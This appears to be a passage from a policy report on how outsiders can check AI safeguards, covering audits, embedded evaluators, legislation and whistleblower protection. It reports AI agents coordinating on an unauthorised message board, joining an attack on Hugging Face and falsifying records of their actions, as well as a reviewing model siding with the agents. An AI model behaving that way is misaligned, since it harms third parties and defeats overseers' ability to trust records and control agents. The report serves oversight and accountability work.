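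Rite Aid settled but disputed the allegations, saying they concerned a pilot in a limited number of stores. It had stopped using the technology more than three years earlier, around the time Reuters published an investigation of it. For eight years, Rite Aid's own arrangements had not required anyone to check whether the matches were right.

The FTC's order banned Rite Aid from using facial recognition for security for five years. It also required the company to test any similar system it might use later, both before use and regularly afterwards, and to shut the system down if the company could not control the risks to customers. These terms combine routine data collection with a stop condition and make the company responsible for showing that the safeguard works. "Control the risks" is a vaguer threshold than a maximum rate of false matches, but a fixed rate might have been too strict for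 a small shop and too lax for a chain that scans millions of faces. Rite Aid was already in bankruptcy when the FTC announced the order, and it closed its last stores in October 2025, so nobody will learn how well the terms would have worked there.

### Powers to block a model

Three proposals in the US Congress would let the federal government block a dangerous AI model, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None had become law by early December 2026. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and a system of evaluations, and would leave stronger state laws in place.

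- The revised FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, includes the blocking power but sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

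Whether a regulator must approve a model or can only block it determines who has to produce the evidence. If a company needs approval, it has to make its case before release, and a slow regulator delays useful models as well as dangerous ones. If the regulator can only block, it has to find the danger itself, often in data that the company holds. Without binding standards, it may also have to argue about how dangerous is too dangerous each time it wants to act.

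If a company plans to publish a model's weights, a stop condition has to take effect before release, because once people have downloaded the weights, no regulator can get them all back. Other systems can be stopped after release. California could take Cruise's cars off the road in a day, and a company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, although hospitals and businesses that depend on it would suffer.

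## What can outside checkers find, and what access do they need?

California could take Cruise's cars off the road in a day, but it learned about the dragging from another agency, not from Cruise. Outside checkers can report what a company leaves out if they have enough access to see it. The table lists six kinds of outside check, from the one that needs the least access to the one that needs the most, and shows which of the five premises each can test.

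| Outside check | The safeguard exists | People use it as described | It works at the claimed rate | It covers the relevant cases | It keeps working after changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public testing | Only if its effect is visible | No | For the testers' own requests | Can find gaps | Yes, if repeated |
| Independent sensors | Only if its effect is visible | No | Only with a count of all uses | In the places they watch | Yes |
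| Commissioned audit | Yes | If the contract includes it | Yes, on the company's data | If the contract includes it | Until the next change |
| Invited investigation | If the host agrees | For one incident | Seldom | Can find gaps | No |
| Embedded assessor | Yes | Yes | Yes | Within the agreed access | While the access lasts |
| Government inspector | Yes | Yes | Yes | Wherever the law reaches | Yes, with enough staff |

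No checker can prove that a safeguard covers every case, because attackers keep inventing new ones.

### Testing and watching from outside

Anyone with an account can test a released product, as Reuters did with Grok. Gray Swan, a security startup, does this on a larger scale through public contests in which people try to make AI models break their rules. Suppose testers put three models through 25 scenarios that allow cheating, and the models cheat in 1%, 4% and 50% of runs.

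If each scenario gets the same number of runs, a model that always cheats in one scenario and never in the others scores 4%. The gap between the first two models could therefore come from a single scenario, but the third must have cheated in at least 13 scenarios. Outside testers can repeat such tests on every new model and notice when one gets worse. They can't see whether a company runs its monitors on the models it uses internally. A company could also train its next model to do well on similar scenarios.

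Companies also invite outsiders to test models before release, and OpenAI has supported such tests on early versions of its models since GPT-4. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a nearly finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks depend on the controls around a model, for example on whether monitors cover every use of it.

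Independent sensors record what happens in real use. Austin's bus cameras caught Waymo's cars, for example. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that Hugging Face used its own records to reconstruct about 17,600 automated actions by OpenAI's agents over two and a half days. A victim's records can prove that agents got in, but they can't show how often agents elsewhere tried and failed, or which safeguard should have stopped them.

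### Commissioned audits

An auditor the company hires can inspect the safeguard itself, but the company chooses the auditor and writes the contract. Some New York employers paid for bias audits of their hiring tools and then declined to post them. The same problem could arise with the six companies in the White House accord, which have until 31 December to hire outside auditors.

An experiment on pollution audits suggests how to make auditors more truthful. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat normally chose and paid their own auditors, who tended to report emissions just under the legal limit when the true figure was higher. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues changed the system for about half of several hundred factories. They assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, and had others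 repeat some of the measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited cut their pollution. Auditing an AI company takes rarer skills than measuring emissions, so there may be too few qualified auditors to assign at random, but central payment and repeat checks would still be possible.

### Six days at OpenAI

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI invited two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research to investigate. They spent six days on site over three visits between 29 July and 16 August, and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They found that about 1,200 agents had used the unauthorised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of those agents had joined the attack.

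OpenAI chose the period to be investigated, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records came from 7 July or later. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, mainly about which models took part, what they did and how they reasoned. They left out the effectiveness of the safeguards, the agents' earlier message boards, the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, and OpenAI's planned repairs. The investigators could therefore show that isolation had failed to keep agents apart, but not how often it had failed before or whether the repairs would work.

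The outside checkers could not run the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents, and OpenAI said its own researchers did not have access to it either. For the first two visits, they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third, they received nearly 1,200, selected by whether the agent had used the message board. Greenblatt wrote that their understanding "shifted greatly" after that (Jackson and Ford, 2026, *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*). The original plan was for a single two-day visit, and OpenAI deserves credit for inviting them back, though it could have declined to.

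Wijk and colleagues tested whether the larger set was complete by drawing 100 messages at random and looking for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that agents in the set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. In about 7% of the transcripts, however, agents had falsified the record of what they had done. All the falsifications found were small, obvious experiments, but Wijk and colleagues could not rule out subtler ones, or that agents had at some point succeeded in deleting evidence.

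The amount of material was another obstacle. Many transcripts were millions of tokens (word fragments) long. Even at one million each, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 65,000 hours to read them, or more than 30 working years. The investigators delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They caught it making errors and taking the agents' side too readily, and they were not confident they would have noticed if it had lied.

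OpenAI could redact any non-public information, and it limited the published report to 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, although the private version had more than 100. The investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from the redactions they mention. They stand by their findings, but they acknowledge in a footnote that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of their decisions in drafting and in negotiating redactions. Any investigator who depends on companies for future invitations will have this worry.

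According to The Decoder's summary, METR had published a list of what a full investigation would need, including the ability to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff, and search the training data for similar behaviour. METR thought this could take weeks or months. The investigators at OpenAI had some of the transcripts and interviews, but could not find out how training had produced the behaviour or whether the agents would have done something worse.

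### What the embedded assessors agreed to

An embedded assessor can investigate without waiting for an incident. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to giving outside evaluators employee-like access, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had started. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members have company equipment and workspace. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a nonprofit research lab), and Goodfire (a company that studies the inner workings of models).

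| Assessor | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff with employee-like access | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto a report |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months; selected models, training data and monitoring records | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information |
| METR at OpenAI | Records and versions of the model from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a test of its monitors may follow | Independent, but OpenAI can redact confidential information |
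| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December; a handful of models and selected internal tests | Nothing about internal-only models; OpenAI can request redactions |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings made public |

Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI decides whether to grant each request for more access, although Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. The most serious restriction is that Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models. An internal-only model did most of the damage at Hugging Face, and if Transluce found similar behaviour in another, it could tell a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board but not the public.

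Apollo faces a different restriction. It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, according to the terms quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. If an engineer mentioned that a monitor had been off for a month, Apollo would have to find the gap in the records or ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from unverified rumours, but it makes it harder to use information from the people most likely to know that a documented safeguard isn't in use.

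Apollo's team must also inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee it has not approved in advance, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots and thinks OpenAI chose credible partners, but he concludes, correctly on the published terms, that the pilots fall short of Altman's promise.

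Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's principles also allow it to ask assessors to delay publication so that it has time to fix what they find. Such a delay is normal for a software weakness that attackers could exploit. A fixed limit on the delay would prevent a company from taking so long over a repair that the finding no longer matters.

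METR and Transluce take no payment from the companies they assess, but they do accept free computing. At OpenAI, the three investigators used about $400,000 worth of computing in six days, so even unpaid assessors depend on the company for their tools. Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially. But Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). A partner with that much at stake may find it hard to publish something that would end the partnership. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation.

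Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that even METR is too close to Anthropic. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. But a bank can't dismiss its supervisors, and Gyges objects that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority whenever it likes. Gyges's argument about METR's power is strong, but METR's published reviews count against the charge that it is too friendly with Anthropic to criticise it. In May, METR (2026) found that a section of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and Anthropic planned changes in response.

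### What readers of METR's Anthropic assessment can check

METR's November assessment of how fast Anthropic's research is accelerating is the best example so far of what the public gains when an outside checker has deep access. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR published its assessment a week after they finished.

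Readers can see how much the estimate depends on METR's choices, and critics can use METR's figures to argue for a lower number. In the main analysis, the scores of Anthropic's models on a combined index of tests had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable methods gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers gave 1.4. METR also estimated that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, but said this estimate was substantially uncertain.

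Readers can't check why most of the team settled on about two, because that judgment also rested on evidence that Anthropic redacted. METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to Brinsa, METR wrote that readers must rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them as protecting commercially sensitive details.

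Redaction was a smaller problem in METR's earlier work. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where noted, none of the four companies had removed information important to its conclusions. That report covered misbehaving agents, while the November report covered how fast Anthropic can build better models, which is probably the information its competitors most want. Anthropic could reduce the problem without publishing the evidence by showing the redacted material to a second evaluator with no ties to METR. That evaluator would publish only whether it reached the same estimate.

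### Inspectors with legal powers

Jackson and Ford object that OpenAI, with all its financial incentives, decided who investigated the Hugging Face incident and what they could see. Cotra, one of the investigators, agrees that the public shouldn't have to rely on companies to invite investigators. GovAI has proposed mandatory independent investigations of serious incidents.

The companies limit access mainly for security. Anthropic says that some of its safety information would help malicious actors and that some, such as details of training, is commercially sensitive. Each additional person with access could also leak information or have an account stolen. These are good reasons to screen investigators and restrict what they publish, but weaker reasons to let the company choose the questions. A screened investigator can study whether a monitor was running just as safely as they can study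 what the agents said to each other.

Accident investigators can already see more than they are allowed to publish. Congress gave the National Transportation Safety Board the power to demand records and testimony, so Boeing could not have set the dates or questions for the board's inquiry. The law bars the board from publishing cockpit voice recordings, though it can release transcripts, and its conclusions about causes cannot be used as evidence in damages suits. A similar body for AI could read everything a company holds and publish its findings without the details that would help an attacker.

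Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, and fine a company that refuses. But these powers may not cover models that a company never intends to release. In the United States, the draft SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*.

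Having legal power doesn't mean an agency has the skill to use it well. New York City's staff overlooked most of the potential problems in the hiring audits they reviewed. Jackson and Ford also acknowledge that government control has many potential pitfalls. An agency might hire METR's researchers and give them powers that no company can withdraw, but that would leave fewer independent people to check the agency. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that assessments may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions, and this applies to a government inspectorate too.

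### Protecting whistleblowers and independent testers

Employees often know what outside testers can't see, such as whether anyone switched a monitor on. California's SB 53 bars developers of the most powerful models from retaliating against staff who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53. Staff can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it.

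The protection covers only employees whose work involves the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who notices agents online must rely on more general laws. The danger must also be very serious, and an employee who had reported OpenAI's message board in May could not have been sure that it qualified. EU law is broader, since it also protects contractors and former employees who report violations of the AI Act.

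OpenAI fired three safety employees in the autumn. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators, NPR reports. After the firings, the three said publicly that they feared OpenAI was retreating from its promise on embedded evaluators, so that criticism doesn't explain why they were fired. Later investigators will need a different contact, and current employees may be more careful about what they tell outsiders.

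Independent testers have less protection. A researcher who tries to get dangerous answers from a chatbot usually breaks the terms of use and can lose their account or be sued. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes that companies promise not to sue or suspend people who test in good faith and responsibly disclose what they find. Since 2022 the US Justice Department has told prosecutors not to bring computer hacking charges over good-faith security research. But that policy doesn't bind companies, and persuading a chatbot to produce a sexualised image may not count as security research.

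Testing some safeguards can break the law. In Britain, a tester who checks whether an image generator can produce child sexual abuse material commits an offence if the safeguard fails. In November 2025 the British government proposed changing the law to let authorised developers and child protection charities run such tests.
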